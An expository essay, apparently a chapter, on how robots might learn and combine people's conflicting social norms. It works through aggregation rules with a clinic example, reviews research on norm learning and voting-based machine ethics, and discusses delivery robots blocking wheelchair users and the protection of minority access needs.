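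The models' estimates missed the survey averages by between 0.68 and 0.93 points on a scale spanning five points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, one randomly chosen local person would miss by about 1.2 points, so a model would usually be more accurate. But the average of four such people would miss by only about 0.6. For a single behaviour in a single place, a designer could therefore get a better estimate than any of the four models by averaging the ratings of four local people, provided they were chosen at random and not because they were willing to talk about robots.

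A language model is more useful for choosing survey questions than for answering them. It can sort thousands of behaviours into those that are obviously fine, those that are obviously wrong and those rated near zero, between the two. Designers can then spend their survey budget on the last group. They would also need to ask about some of the "obvious" cases, because a model can be wrong about one, such as reading in church, with no sign of uncertainty in its answer.

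This check matters more because language models are already used at several stages of the process. GPT-3 proposed the behaviours in NormBank. *NormAct* trained a small model to suggest norms to a robot, using descriptions that GPT-5.4 wrote and people screened, and used GPT-4o-mini to score part of the benchmark. If models tend to make the same mistake about what people do in church, that mistake could pass through every automated stage and go unnoticed until a member of the congregation objected to the robot's behaviour.

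## Rules for combining conflicting reports

Even if the clinic with the waiting-room robot gets careful answers directly from all its patients, it has to turn a hundred different answers into one instruction. The procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule, and two reasonable rules can produce different instructions from the same answers.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views (aggregation). Baum argues that designers have to make all three choices before the system starts learning. A robot can't decide whose views count by asking people, for example, because it would already need to know whom to ask.

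The way preferences are measured can change the result even with a single respondent. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would go slower and use less fuel. Likewise, a patient may tick "I don't mind" on the clinic's form and then ask the receptionist not to say her name aloud.

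Baum also describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose designers did not choose a rule for combining what users taught it. Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so the people who wrote to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. A waiting-room robot that adjusted itself after every comment would have a milder version of this problem, since one opinionated receptionist could outweigh hundreds of patients.

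### A hundred patients and three options

The robot can call patients' names, send each of them a private text message, or stay silent and leave them to watch a screen. Sixty patients (group A) like hearing their names, and the other forty (group B) don't. Everyone rates each option from −3, very inappropriate, to +3, very appropriate. The ratings are invented:

| | Names | Text | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
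| Group A's rating (60 people) | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Group B's rating (40 people) | −3 | +1 | +2 |
| First choices | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Borda points | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Pooled mean | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the less satisfied group | −3 | +1 | −1 |

Under majority rule, the robot calls patients by name, because this is the first choice of 60 patients and also wins a head-to-head vote against either of the other options.

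The Borda count uses each patient's whole ranking. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. Names win again, with 120 points.

The pooled mean gives a different result. It is (60 × 2 − 40 × 3) / 100 = 0 for names and 1 for texts, so the robot sends texts. A rule that protects the worst-off group also favours texts. It scores each option by the lowest rating any group gives it, then picks the option with the highest score.

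Texts are nobody's first choice, but both groups find them acceptable. Averaging worked badly for the companion robot in the cinema because the robot could only talk or keep quiet. Averaging works better here because one of the options is a compromise.

The rules also respond differently when the mix of patients changes. Under majority rule and Borda, names win whenever group A makes up more than half of the patients. Texts can never win under Borda, because everyone ranks them second and they get 100 points whatever the split. Under the pooled mean, texts win when group A makes up between a third and four-fifths.

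One weakness of Borda is that adding an option nobody ranks first can change the result. Suppose the clinic adds a fourth option, in which the robot walks up to the patient and waits there without speaking. Group A ranks this last, and group B ranks it just above names. With four options, a first place is worth three points, so names and silence now get 180 points each, the new option gets 40, and texts win with 200. The clinic could therefore influence a Borda vote by choosing which options to list on the form.

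### What the rules assume about strength of feeling

Majority rule and Borda use only the order in which people rank the options, so they don't require one person's +2 to mean the same as another's. This is an advantage because people use rating scales differently. But these rules also don't account for how much each group has at stake. For example, if names are replaced with texts, each patient in group A loses one point and each patient in group B gains four.

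Using the pooled mean assumes that a point represents the same strength of feeling for everybody. If a point from group B represented only a third as much feeling as a point from group A, the corrected means would be 0.8 for names and 0.73 for texts, and names would rank higher. Reversing the result takes a large correction like this one, so the case for texts doesn't depend on the two groups using the scale in exactly the same way.

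The mean does not require people to share a zero point. A patient who marks everything one point lower than her sister lowers all three means by the same amount, which leaves the winner unchanged. (This works only if every patient rates every option. In surveys that give each person a random selection, harsh markers can drag down whichever options they happened to get.)

A common zero does matter for the worst-off rule, because the clinic has to know which group is less satisfied. If the members of one group tend to give low ratings, the rule will keep favouring them even when they are content. The rule also requires someone to decide how to divide patients into groups. If the clinic treated each patient as a group of one, a single patient who rated both names and texts at −3 and silence at 0 would leave the robot silent for everyone.

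Some patients may hold what psychologists call a protected value, a conviction they won't trade against anything else. A patient who believes a clinic must never announce anyone's name can't express this with a score of −3, so enough people with mild preferences could outvote her. But if the clinic recorded such convictions as infinitely strong, it would have no answer when two patients held opposite ones. Baum acknowledges that capping the strength of people's views distorts them, and any scale with a lowest number imposes such a cap.

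Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in group A reported +3 for names and −3 for the other two options, the mean for names would be 0.6 and the means for texts and silence would be negative. Even if group B then reported +3 for texts and silence, names would still have the highest mean. The clinic could use the median instead, which extreme answers barely affect, but group A makes up more than half of the patients, so the median rating of every option would be group A's rating and the robot would still call out names.

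### Learning a norm one answer at a time

The clinic's form collects everyone's answers at once, but a robot that learns on the job gets them gradually. The robot also has to distinguish a question nobody has answered from one that people dispute, and it can't do that with a single number.

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows a robot to leave some of its evidence uncommitted. Suppose the robot puts a weight of 0.5 on "people may talk here", 0.2 on "people may not" and 0.3 on "one or the other". Its belief that people may talk is 0.5, the weight that directly supports that claim. The claim's plausibility is 0.8, the total weight that doesn't contradict it. The robot stores both numbers as an interval, [0.5, 0.8]. If it has no evidence, the interval is [0, 1].

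Each new answer then moves both ends of the interval:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value given the new answer

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A large p₂ makes the robot revise its conclusions quickly. Designers can also give some sources more weight than others, for example a librarian over a visitor, which would mean deciding who has more say over the norms.

The researchers tested this on Mechanical Turk workers' yes-or-no answers about what people may do in pictured places, giving every worker equal weight. A simulated agent learned first about a library and then about a boardroom. All the workers accepted reading in the library, and the agent ended with an interval of [0.63, 1.0] for it. Only 42% accepted talking there, and the interval was [0.27, 0.64]. The agent had no data on drinking in the library, so that interval stayed at [0, 1].

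Where this agent had data, its intervals were 0.36 to 0.38 wide, whether people had been unanimous or nearly evenly split. The width therefore reflects how many people have answered, and disagreement affects only the interval's position. This helps a robot decide whether to ask more people, because an interval of [0, 1] is a reason to ask, while a narrow interval around 0.4 means that one more answer won't help much.

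But the interval doesn't distinguish one community with mixed views from two communities with clear and opposite ones. A second agent in the same test was unsure where it was while crossing from the library to the boardroom, so it counted some answers towards both places. Everyone had accepted talking in the boardroom, and this agent's interval for talking in the library came out at [0.57, 0.78], narrower than the first agent's and entirely above the true figure of 0.42. Mixing two sets of norms had made it more certain and less accurate, and a robot that mixed reports from two communities could go wrong in the same way.

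The update also doesn't limit how often one person can answer. If each new answer has a weight of 1/30, a receptionist who says "yes" thirty times can move the robot's belief from 0 to 0.64 on her own. Recording who gave each answer and counting only the latest one from each person would prevent this.

### Zadeh's objection

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out a well-known problem with how Dempster-Shafer theory handles conflicting sources. Dempster's original rule pairs each claim from one source with each claim from the other and multiplies their weights. It then discards the pairs that contradict each other and scales up the remaining products so that they sum to 1.

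Suppose one source gives a weight of 0.99 to "calling names is obligatory" and 0.01 to "it is optional". Another gives 0.99 to "it is forbidden" and 0.01 to "it is optional". The two sources overlap only on "optional", which gets a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the remainder up to 1. The robot therefore treats it as certain that calling names is optional, although each source gave that a weight of only 0.01.

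Zadeh's objection would disqualify the rule for settling disputes about norms, but it doesn't apply to Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's algorithm, which uses a weighted average instead. The average comes from a later method called evidence filtering, which they chose partly because of the trouble with conflicting evidence. If the two sources counted equally, it would give 0.495 to "obligatory", 0.495 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional". The objection could apply to another robot that uses Dempster-Shafer theory, depending on the rule its designers chose.

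Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, ran the same framework on a real humanoid robot, Pepper. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two of each of five kinds, including libraries and kitchens. At each place, it asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do, and the experimenter typed the answers.

The experimenter told Pepper that it may not talk quietly in the first library but may in the second. Pepper recorded a single vague answer, [0, 0.5], for libraries in general. The two libraries may really have had different rules, and a robot that remembered them separately would have had a definite answer for each. One person gave every answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when members of a community disagree.

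### One community or several

Before combining reports, designers could check whether the reports describe a single community's norms. Anthropologists have used cultural consensus models for this since Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced them in 1986. The basic model assumes that a community has one set of right answers and that its members differ only in how well they know those answers.

If that is true, the agreement between two people depends on how much each of them knows. Suppose that person i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, and person j knows a share Dⱼ. They match whenever both know the answer and half of the time otherwise. If m is the share of questions on which they match, then

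Dᵢ × Dⱼ = 2m − 1

Suppose the clinic asks 20 questions about the robot. Two patients from group A give the same answer to 18, so m is 0.9 and the product, 2m − 1, is 0.8, which means that each knows about 89% of the answers. Patients in group B agree with each other equally often. But a patient from A and one from B match on only six questions, which gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. Two people who shared a set of right answers would match on half of the questions even if both guessed every time, so a clearly negative product suggests that the two groups have different sets of right answers.

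With real data, researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain who agrees with whom. By a common rule of thumb, the reports come from one community if the first dimension is at least three times as large as the second and nobody has a negative score on the first. The clinic's reports would pass the first check, with a ratio of about 3.2, but fail the second, because all 40 patients in group B would have negative scores.

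The method is much worse at finding small communities. If only three patients in a hundred had their own norm, they would look like people who didn't know the local one, and a version of the model that weights people by their knowledge would reduce their influence further. The method also needs each person to answer many questions. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues ran the same algorithm on 30 people's judgments per setting and treated those people as one community. They could have checked the answers for separate communities, because the Mechanical Turk workers had each judged 14 actions per scene.

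If the test finds two communities, the clinic's patients don't share a norm for the robot to discover, and the clinic still has to choose a rule for deciding between the two communities' norms.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Taking a separate vote on each norm can cause another problem, because norms are often linked. Suppose the clinic treats infertility, and three groups of patients of equal size answer three questions:

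| | Does calling a name here reveal why the person came? | Must the robot never reveal why someone came? | May the robot call names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Although each group's answers are consistent, the majority answers contradict one another, because they include that the robot must never reveal why someone came, that calling someone's name reveals this, and that the robot may call people's names.

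Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent views from individuals, counts everyone equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

The clinic could give up the last condition by voting on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. The robot would then not call names. The clinic could instead vote only on the third question, and the robot would call them. Both procedures are consistent, so whoever chooses the procedure also decides whether the robot calls names.

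This case has a better solution because the first question is about facts. If the clinic can show group 3 that calling a person's name in a fertility clinic reveals why they came, group 3 will probably change its answer to the third question. Two of the three groups would then oppose calling names, and the contradiction would disappear.

Robots can end up with norms they cannot obey together, because designers tend to specify norms one at a time. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's algorithm takes in each person's answers as a complete pattern, with 16,384 patterns possible for 14 actions, and their format can represent the link between a ban on talking and a ban on yelling. But the algorithm outputs a separate interval for each action, and nothing guarantees that a robot can obey all the resulting norms at once.

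Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. The robot in the fertility clinic needs both, because it has to weigh privacy against courtesy and also weigh different patients' views. It can pool everyone's views on each consideration and then weigh the considerations, or it can let each person weigh them and then pool the conclusions, and the two orders can give different results.

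### Voting systems for machines

People can't vote directly on a robot's options when nobody knows in advance what those options will be. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead predicted how people would vote. They used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which 1,303,778 people had made about 18 million choices.

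The system first uses these choices to learn how much weight each voter gives to features such as the number of people in danger and whether they are crossing legally. It then averages the weights across all voters. When the car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the outcome with the highest score.

The summary saves time, since a car can't consult a million models in a split second. To measure how much accuracy is lost, the researchers compared its choices with a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. The summary therefore closely matches a vote among the models, but the models themselves may not describe the voters correctly, since each voter had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with fewer features, even 30 choices per voter gave the same winner as the voters'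 true preferences only 84.3% of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that once the summary exists, almost any reasonable voting rule will pick the same winner. The important decision is therefore the earlier one, to average the weights. If the clinic treated its ratings as scores and averaged them, texts would have the highest score. The summary would then describe a population in which texts are the most common first choice, although no patient put them first. Majority rule and Borda would both choose texts for that imaginary population, but names for the actual patients.

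In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how this kind of averaging affects a minority. They modeled two groups, each with uniform preferences, and measured how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. By their formula, a minority of 40% wins about 37% of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all cases, but only about a quarter if they disagree on five cases in six.

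Groups could also misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority can always misreport in a way that cancels out whatever the minority reports. Sometimes neither side can settle on a best report, but whenever both can, the majority wins every dispute. Their model is deliberately simple, and real groups are more varied and less well organised.

A smaller project may be a better model for a clinic. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a system for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. A clinic could ask its staff and some regular patients to answer that many questions, but could hardly ask the same of someone who visits only once.

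### Lotteries and proportional shares

Most of the newer methods come from work on language models, whose developers also have to combine many people's preferences. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they show people pairs of answers, fit a single score to their choices, and train the model to score highly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) classifies RLHF as a form of Borda, so with enough data it would give the clinic's patients a robot that calls their names.

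Single scores work badly when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of patients rank names first, then texts, then silence. Another third rank texts first, then silence, then names. The rest rank silence first, then names, then texts. Two-thirds prefer names to texts, two-thirds prefer texts to silence, and two-thirds prefer silence to names, so majority rule produces no winner. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

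A maximal lottery deals with the circle by choosing an option at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains it as a game in which two players each propose probabilities for the options, one option is drawn from each proposal, and the population votes between the two. The maximal lottery is the proposal that no other can beat on average. In the circular example, it gives each option a probability of one-third. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to training a language model.

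*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) treats people's dissatisfaction with an option as a distance and proves that any option such a lottery might select has a total distance less than 8.124 times that of the best option. A robot could therefore pick one of these options and keep to it, without drawing lots every time. But this limit is loose, and it describes the worst case rather than how well the method would do in an ordinary waiting room.

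The original clinic has no circle because names beat both alternatives. The maximal lottery therefore gives names a probability of 1, so Group B gains nothing from the randomness.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes that each group's favourite option should have a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population, where α is above 0 and at most 1. Borda and maximal lotteries both fail this condition in the clinic because they give silence, group B's favourite, a probability of 0. With α = 1, the robot would call names 60% of the time and stay silent 40% of the time. It could do this by picking a patient at random and following that patient's first choice, a rule that Feffer and colleagues discuss as randomised dictatorship. A major advantage of this rule is that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences.

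It would leave both groups worse off than texts would. Group A's average rating would be 0.8 and group B's would be −1, while both rate texts at +1. The condition depends only on first choices, as the paper notes, so it gives no weight to a compromise that is everybody's second choice. A weaker version would allow such a compromise. With α = 0.5, the robot would have to use names at least 30% of the time and silence at least 20%, and it could send texts the rest of the time.

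Proportional shares make more sense where no compromise is acceptable. Even then, the clinic would do better with a timetable than with a lottery. If the robot stayed silent on Tuesdays and Thursdays, group B would get its 40% and could book appointments on those days.

### Running a rule on a robot

None of these methods demands much computing in a waiting room. A hundred patients and three options make 300 ratings, and the robot has plenty of time, so it doesn't need the summary that Noothigattu and colleagues built for cars. The harder requirements concern what people have to report and what the clinic has to decide:

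| Rule | What each patient reports | What the clinic has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A choice between each pair of options | What to do if the majorities form a circle |
| Borda | A ranking of the whole list | Which options go on the list |
| Pooled mean | A rating of every option | Whether a point means the same to everyone |
| Worst-off group | A rating of every option, and a group | Which groups to compare, and how to treat harsh markers |
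| Proportional lottery | A first choice | Whether patients will accept a robot that varies |
| Dempster-Shafer average | Yes or no to each action | How fast to learn, and how to act on an interval |

The worst-off rule needs enough people in every group. If a group has only five respondents and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for its mean is about ±1.3. The smallest groups will then often appear worst off by chance, and the robot will follow a few people's unrepresentative answers.

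The mean suits the planning software that Malle and colleagues describe, because the software needs a force for each norm and a mean rating can supply one. Majority rule and the Borda count produce only a ranking. A robot could use it to determine that names rank above texts, but not how much delay to accept to respect that ranking. A designer who preferred majority rule would have to measure strength of feeling separately.

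The robot also needs a second choice, because some patients have no phone and can't receive a text. It should store the result for every option and check which options are available for each patient. Under the pooled mean, it would choose silence (0.2) over names (0) for a patient without a phone.

A robot that uses Dempster-Shafer intervals still needs a rule for acting on them, which Ayub and Wagner left for future work. For example, the interval for talking in the library is [0.27, 0.64]. A rule that allows talking only when the lower end is above 0.5 would keep the robot quiet, while a rule that requires only the upper end to be above 0.5 would let it talk. The cautious rule suits acts that are hard to undo, such as announcing a patient's name, and the permissive rule suits acts that the robot can stop as soon as somebody objects.

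## Local majorities and the disabled and minority users they override

Following the local majority is easy to explain, and it lets anyone who knows the local custom predict what the robot will do, which matters when a heavy machine is coming down a corridor. Some norms also work only if everyone follows the same one, so a robot that keeps left in a building where people keep right will get in the way. Following the majority also respects a community's right to govern itself, since people who meet a robot every day have a better claim to decide how it behaves than a designer who will never meet it.

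All of this assumes that everyone knows which community is the local one.

### Twelve patients or two hundred people

A robot carrying supplies along a ward corridor can announce itself aloud or stay silent. Of the ward's 12 patients, 10 want silence. Of the 200 people in the building, including those patients, 140 accept spoken announcements. Suppose that 15 of the ward's 20 staff accept them too:

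| Who counts | Accept announcements | Want silence | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward's patients | 2 | 10 | Stays silent |
| The ward's patients and staff | 17 | 15 | Speaks |
| Everyone in the building | 140 | 60 | Speaks |

The instruction changes although nobody has changed their mind. As Baum's point about standing implies, another vote can't settle where the boundary should be.

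It makes more sense to decide whose norms apply by asking who has to live with the robot's behaviour. In a hospital corridor, the patients hear every announcement from their beds and can't leave, while most other people pass through in a minute, so the ward has the stronger claim to decide about noise. But a fast robot could injure anyone who walks there, so everyone in the building should have a say about its speed. The group that should decide may therefore differ from one norm to the next, even in a single corridor.

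In 2022 Chicago's City Council approved a trial of food-delivery robots on pavements, according to the city's announcement, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. In early 2026 Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward, asked residents whether two robot companies should expand there. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports about 500 replies. According to the ward's newsletter, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. La Spata refused the expansion but let one company keep operating in the part of the ward it already served.

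The council had approved a trial and the residents rejected an expansion, so they were answering slightly different questions, but what happened on these pavements still depended on whether the city or the ward had the final say. The survey reached only people who cared enough to reply, so it is weak evidence of what most of the ward thinks. Accessibility was among the residents' concerns, so a local majority can also help disabled people.

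A smaller group can still override a minority when it sets the norm. If a hospital ward votes for a silent robot and two patients are outvoted, one of them may be blind and need to hear it coming.

### A robot on the kerb ramp

A norm that robots wait at the corner for the lights to change is harmless to most pedestrians, who can step off the kerb anywhere. But a wheelchair user needs the kerb ramp, the short slope between the pavement and the road, and a waiting robot can block it.

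In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a Starship delivery robot blocking the ramp ahead. It didn't move, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot* (2019), she describes forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

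The university stopped testing the robots that day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Four days after Ackerman spoke to the company and the university, the robots were back, with more people watching them. Starship also changed the robots' software, and the full service opened in January, as Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports. Most of the messages Ackerman received were supportive, but some accused her of whining, since no car had hit her.

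TribLive reports that Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was stuck behind a robot idling on a ramp for three changes of the traffic lights. Girma (2020), who uses a guide dog, waited for a robot to recognise her as a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move.

In September 2025 Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was trying to overtake a Serve Robotics delivery robot in West Hollywood on his mobility scooter. The robot cut across him and stopped, and they collided. He was unhurt, but told CBS News, in *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision with delivery robot* (2025), that he would have fallen if he had been on crutches. Serve said the system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had instead put the robot in his path. It described the full stop that followed as the robot's fail-safe state.

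Stopping a robot is safe only for people who can easily get round it. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities for *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*. Three pointed out that a robot might stop directly in their wheelchair's path. Turning a manual wheelchair aside takes effort and careful steering. Others said they would have to leave the pavement, perhaps with no way back up, or cross grass that a wheelchair can sink into.

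Most pedestrians in Pittsburgh probably never wanted robots to block ramps. But if designers had asked them to rate "the robot waits at the corner for the lights", they would have approved without thinking about ramps. A majority can exclude people without ill will because nobody thinks of them when answering the question.

A lack of complaints is also weak reassurance. A Santa Monica official told Next City, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, that his city rarely receives complaints about its 50 to 100 robots. This is evidence that most people there can live with them. But wheelchair users are a small share of pedestrians, and two of Han and colleagues' participants said they would change their route to avoid a robot. People who do this no longer encounter the problem they would have reported.

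Toronto acted before it had a case as serious as Ackerman's. Its Accessibility Advisory Committee asked for restrictions because people with low vision or limited mobility might not notice a robot in time or be able to get round a stalled one. The committee's proposal exempted mobility scooters, according to Global News. In December 2021 the council banned robots from pavements and cycle lanes until a provincial trial was in place, as Carey (2021) reports in *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*. The ban was still in force in June 2026, when MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* surveyed the backlash against delivery robots.

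### Walking pace, speech and eye contact

Designers also have to make assumptions about how people move and communicate. Nine of Han and colleagues' participants doubted that a robot could navigate around them, because their mobility aids make them move differently from people on foot. One participant worried about voice recognition, particularly of accents, and preferred a screen. A robot may work well for nearly everyone but fail the same few people every day if it treats a slow walker as someone who has stopped to let it pass, or an unclear voice as background noise.

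Some robots train the minority to behave like the majority. Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues (2024), in *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, examined 12 reviews of research on robots for autistic people and found that eye-contact training was the most common application. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or painful. Practising it can also teach them to hide their autistic traits, a habit known as masking that can harm mental health. Autistic people in Scotland ranked treatments and interventions 24th out of 25 research topics.

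A study of 142 papers on human-robot interaction found that nearly 90% of researchers had not asked autistic people whether they needed the robots, according to UC San Diego's *Computer science researchers are getting it wrong*. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that only therapists, carers or special educators had a say in 17.7% of studies.

Clinicians are more optimistic about these robots. Vagnetti, Di Nuovo and colleagues (2024), in *Social Robots*, describe them as a promising tool for supporting autistic people. Parents could also argue that a child who doesn't know what other people expect will have a harder time at school and at work. That is a good reason to explain the norm of eye contact to her, but a much weaker reason to drill her in it. Some of the reviews Hundt and colleagues examined also found little good evidence that the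 robots work.

Hundt and colleagues cite research in which autistic people communicated well with one another, and misunderstandings arose mainly between autistic and non-autistic people. This suggests that the two groups have different norms, rather than that one group has failed to learn a single shared norm. But autistic people are a minority in almost any school or hospital, so a robot that follows the local majority will apply the norm of eye contact to them in all of these places.

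Majorities can also override disabled and minority users when people label the data a robot learns from. In Disability Scoop's *Why Robots Are Not Effective Autism Support Tools*, the computer scientist Naba Rizvi, who is autistic, objects that if three people judge whether a sentence is prejudiced against disabled people, developers automatically treat the majority's answer as correct. If one labeller in ten belonged to the affected group and everyone voted with their own group, the affected group would outvote the others on only 2.8% of randomly chosen panels of three.

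### How averaging treats a small minority

Averaging, as Feffer and colleagues found, gives a minority less than its share of disputes. Very small groups lose proportionally more, because of the way their model combines preferences. An arrow represents what each group wants, and its direction records how much weight the group gives to each feature of an outcome. The angle between two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90° they disagree on half of all choices, and at 180° on every one. The system combines the arrows according to the size of each group:

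c = (1 − α)a + αd

Here a is the majority's arrow, d is the minority's, and α is the minority's share of the population. If the possible choices are spread evenly in all directions, then

minority's share of disputes won = angle between c and a ÷ angle between d and a

Suppose that 10% of people use wheelchairs and care only about clear ramps, while everyone else cares only about fast deliveries. If each group's preferences are drawn as an arrow, the two arrows are at right angles, and the average across all people gives speed nine times as much weight as ramps. A robot that follows this average sides with wheelchair users in about 7% of the choices on which the groups disagree, which is less than their 10% share of the population. If the groups were more sharply opposed and disagreed on five choices in six, the figure would be 2.3%.

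Wheelchair users would gain little by exaggerating. A minority of this size can shift the average at most 6.4° from whatever the majority reports, and the majority can cancel that shift by misreporting too. People can do this without coordinating, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

The model counts every dispute equally, so a robot blocking a ramp while the traffic starts to move counts the same as a slightly late lunch. The majority in the model is also more callous than most people are. If the majority came to care about ramps as much as speed, wheelchair users would get the outcome they wanted in about 77% of all choices, up from 54%. Letting them win their full 10% of disputes, without changing anyone's mind, would raise the figure only to 55%. This supports Feffer and colleagues' view that discussion matters as well as the voting rule.

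Persuasion may fail if the majority is prejudiced. Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that some cultures may value members of a minority less, and that a summary of everyone's preferences would include that judgment.

### Preferences and access needs

One of the 15 participants in Han and colleagues' study wanted a robot that passed close by to say "excuse me", as a person would. All 15 said that kerb ramps were irreplaceable. The "excuse me" is a preference, because the participant could still use the pavement if the robot passed in silence. A clear ramp is an access need, because without it a wheelchair user cannot use the crossing, or can use it only with pain, danger or much greater effort.

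Ratings don't distinguish annoyance from harm. A patient who finds a robot's announcements tiresome and one who finds sudden speech painful might both rate the announcements −3. A designer should therefore also ask what would happen to each person if the robot went against their preference. The answer separates the two cases without requiring anyone to show a diagnosis.

The distinction between a need and a preference is partly a matter of degree, since a detour that is trivial in a power wheelchair may be exhausting in a manual one. People could also describe a preference as a need to get their way, just as staff can describe a dislike as a safety concern. But a robot that wrongly treats a preference as a need may only take a slightly longer route, while one that wrongly treats a need as a preference may leave somebody stuck in the road.

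### Protecting access from a vote

The most direct protection is a fixed limit, such as a rule that a robot must never wait on a kerb ramp. The limit applies however few wheelchair users live nearby, and engineers can test whether a robot follows it. But it only helps if it specifies the right behaviour. Pennsylvania law now requires delivery robots to give way to pedestrians, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, but that duty does not obviously apply to a robot that has already stopped. Several of Han and colleagues' participants wanted to be able to order a robot off the pavement with a button or a spoken command, which would cover situations the designers had not foreseen.

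A complete ban like Toronto's is also a fixed limit, but it gives up the benefits of delivery robots. Eighty percent of Han and colleagues' participants were interested in using them, and Ackerman writes that disabled people could benefit greatly from deliveries of food and medicine. Next City also reports that one company's robots send warnings about blocked pavements to a navigation app for blind people. A narrower rule about where robots may wait would preserve these benefits if the robots reliably obeyed it.

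Surveying more disabled people makes designers more likely to learn about a problem, but doesn't give that problem more weight in the population average. If 2% of people rate a behaviour at −3 and the rest rate it at +1, that average is 0.92, whether the survey reaches 20 wheelchair users or 200. The extra answers only make the group's average more precise, which helps if the designers use a rule that protects the worst-off group. Designers can also learn a great deal from a few long interviews. For example, Han and colleagues' participants disagreed about the robot's size, because a large one takes up more of the pavement but a small one is harder to see from a wheelchair.

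A city could instead give disabled residents a veto on matters of access. Toronto's committee could only advise, so the ban depended on councillors agreeing with it. A veto would have protected the same people even if the council had been less sympathetic. But a committee made up mostly of wheelchair users might reject a warning sound that blind people rely on, so each group whose access is at stake would need a seat. A veto also does nothing to produce a better design.

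One argument for involving disabled people in robot design from the start is that the burden of reporting problems should not fall on the people whom a robot has already obstructed. Ackerman wants companies to hire disabled engineers for this reason. Han and colleagues interviewed robot makers, who said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. The researchers then held four workshops that paired disabled people with roboticists to design new robots. The workshops produced ideas and sketches, so they did not test whether the resulting robots would exclude fewer people. Participation is also of limited use if the disabled participants can't change the decision. Hundt and colleagues recommend paying autistic adults or scholars to review proposals and experiments, and treating cancelling a project as a real option.

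A company can combine these remedies. It could use joint design and interviews to discover access needs, turn the clear ones into fixed limits and leave preferences to the local majority. A veto would be most useful where the company has a reason to overlook what it has learned.

### When two access needs conflict

Suppose a blind visitor in the ward corridor needs to hear where the robot is, but sudden speech causes an autistic patient pain. Both have needs rather than mere preferences, and counting the people on each side would be no fairer here than in the kerb ramp case.

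Nine of Han and colleagues' 15 participants wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching. But the researchers interviewed only people with mobility disabilities, so this doesn't show that sound should take priority over quiet. Hundt and colleagues recommend a framework for supporting autistic people that covers both sensory needs and predictability, and making robots more predictable could help resolve the conflict between sound and quiet.

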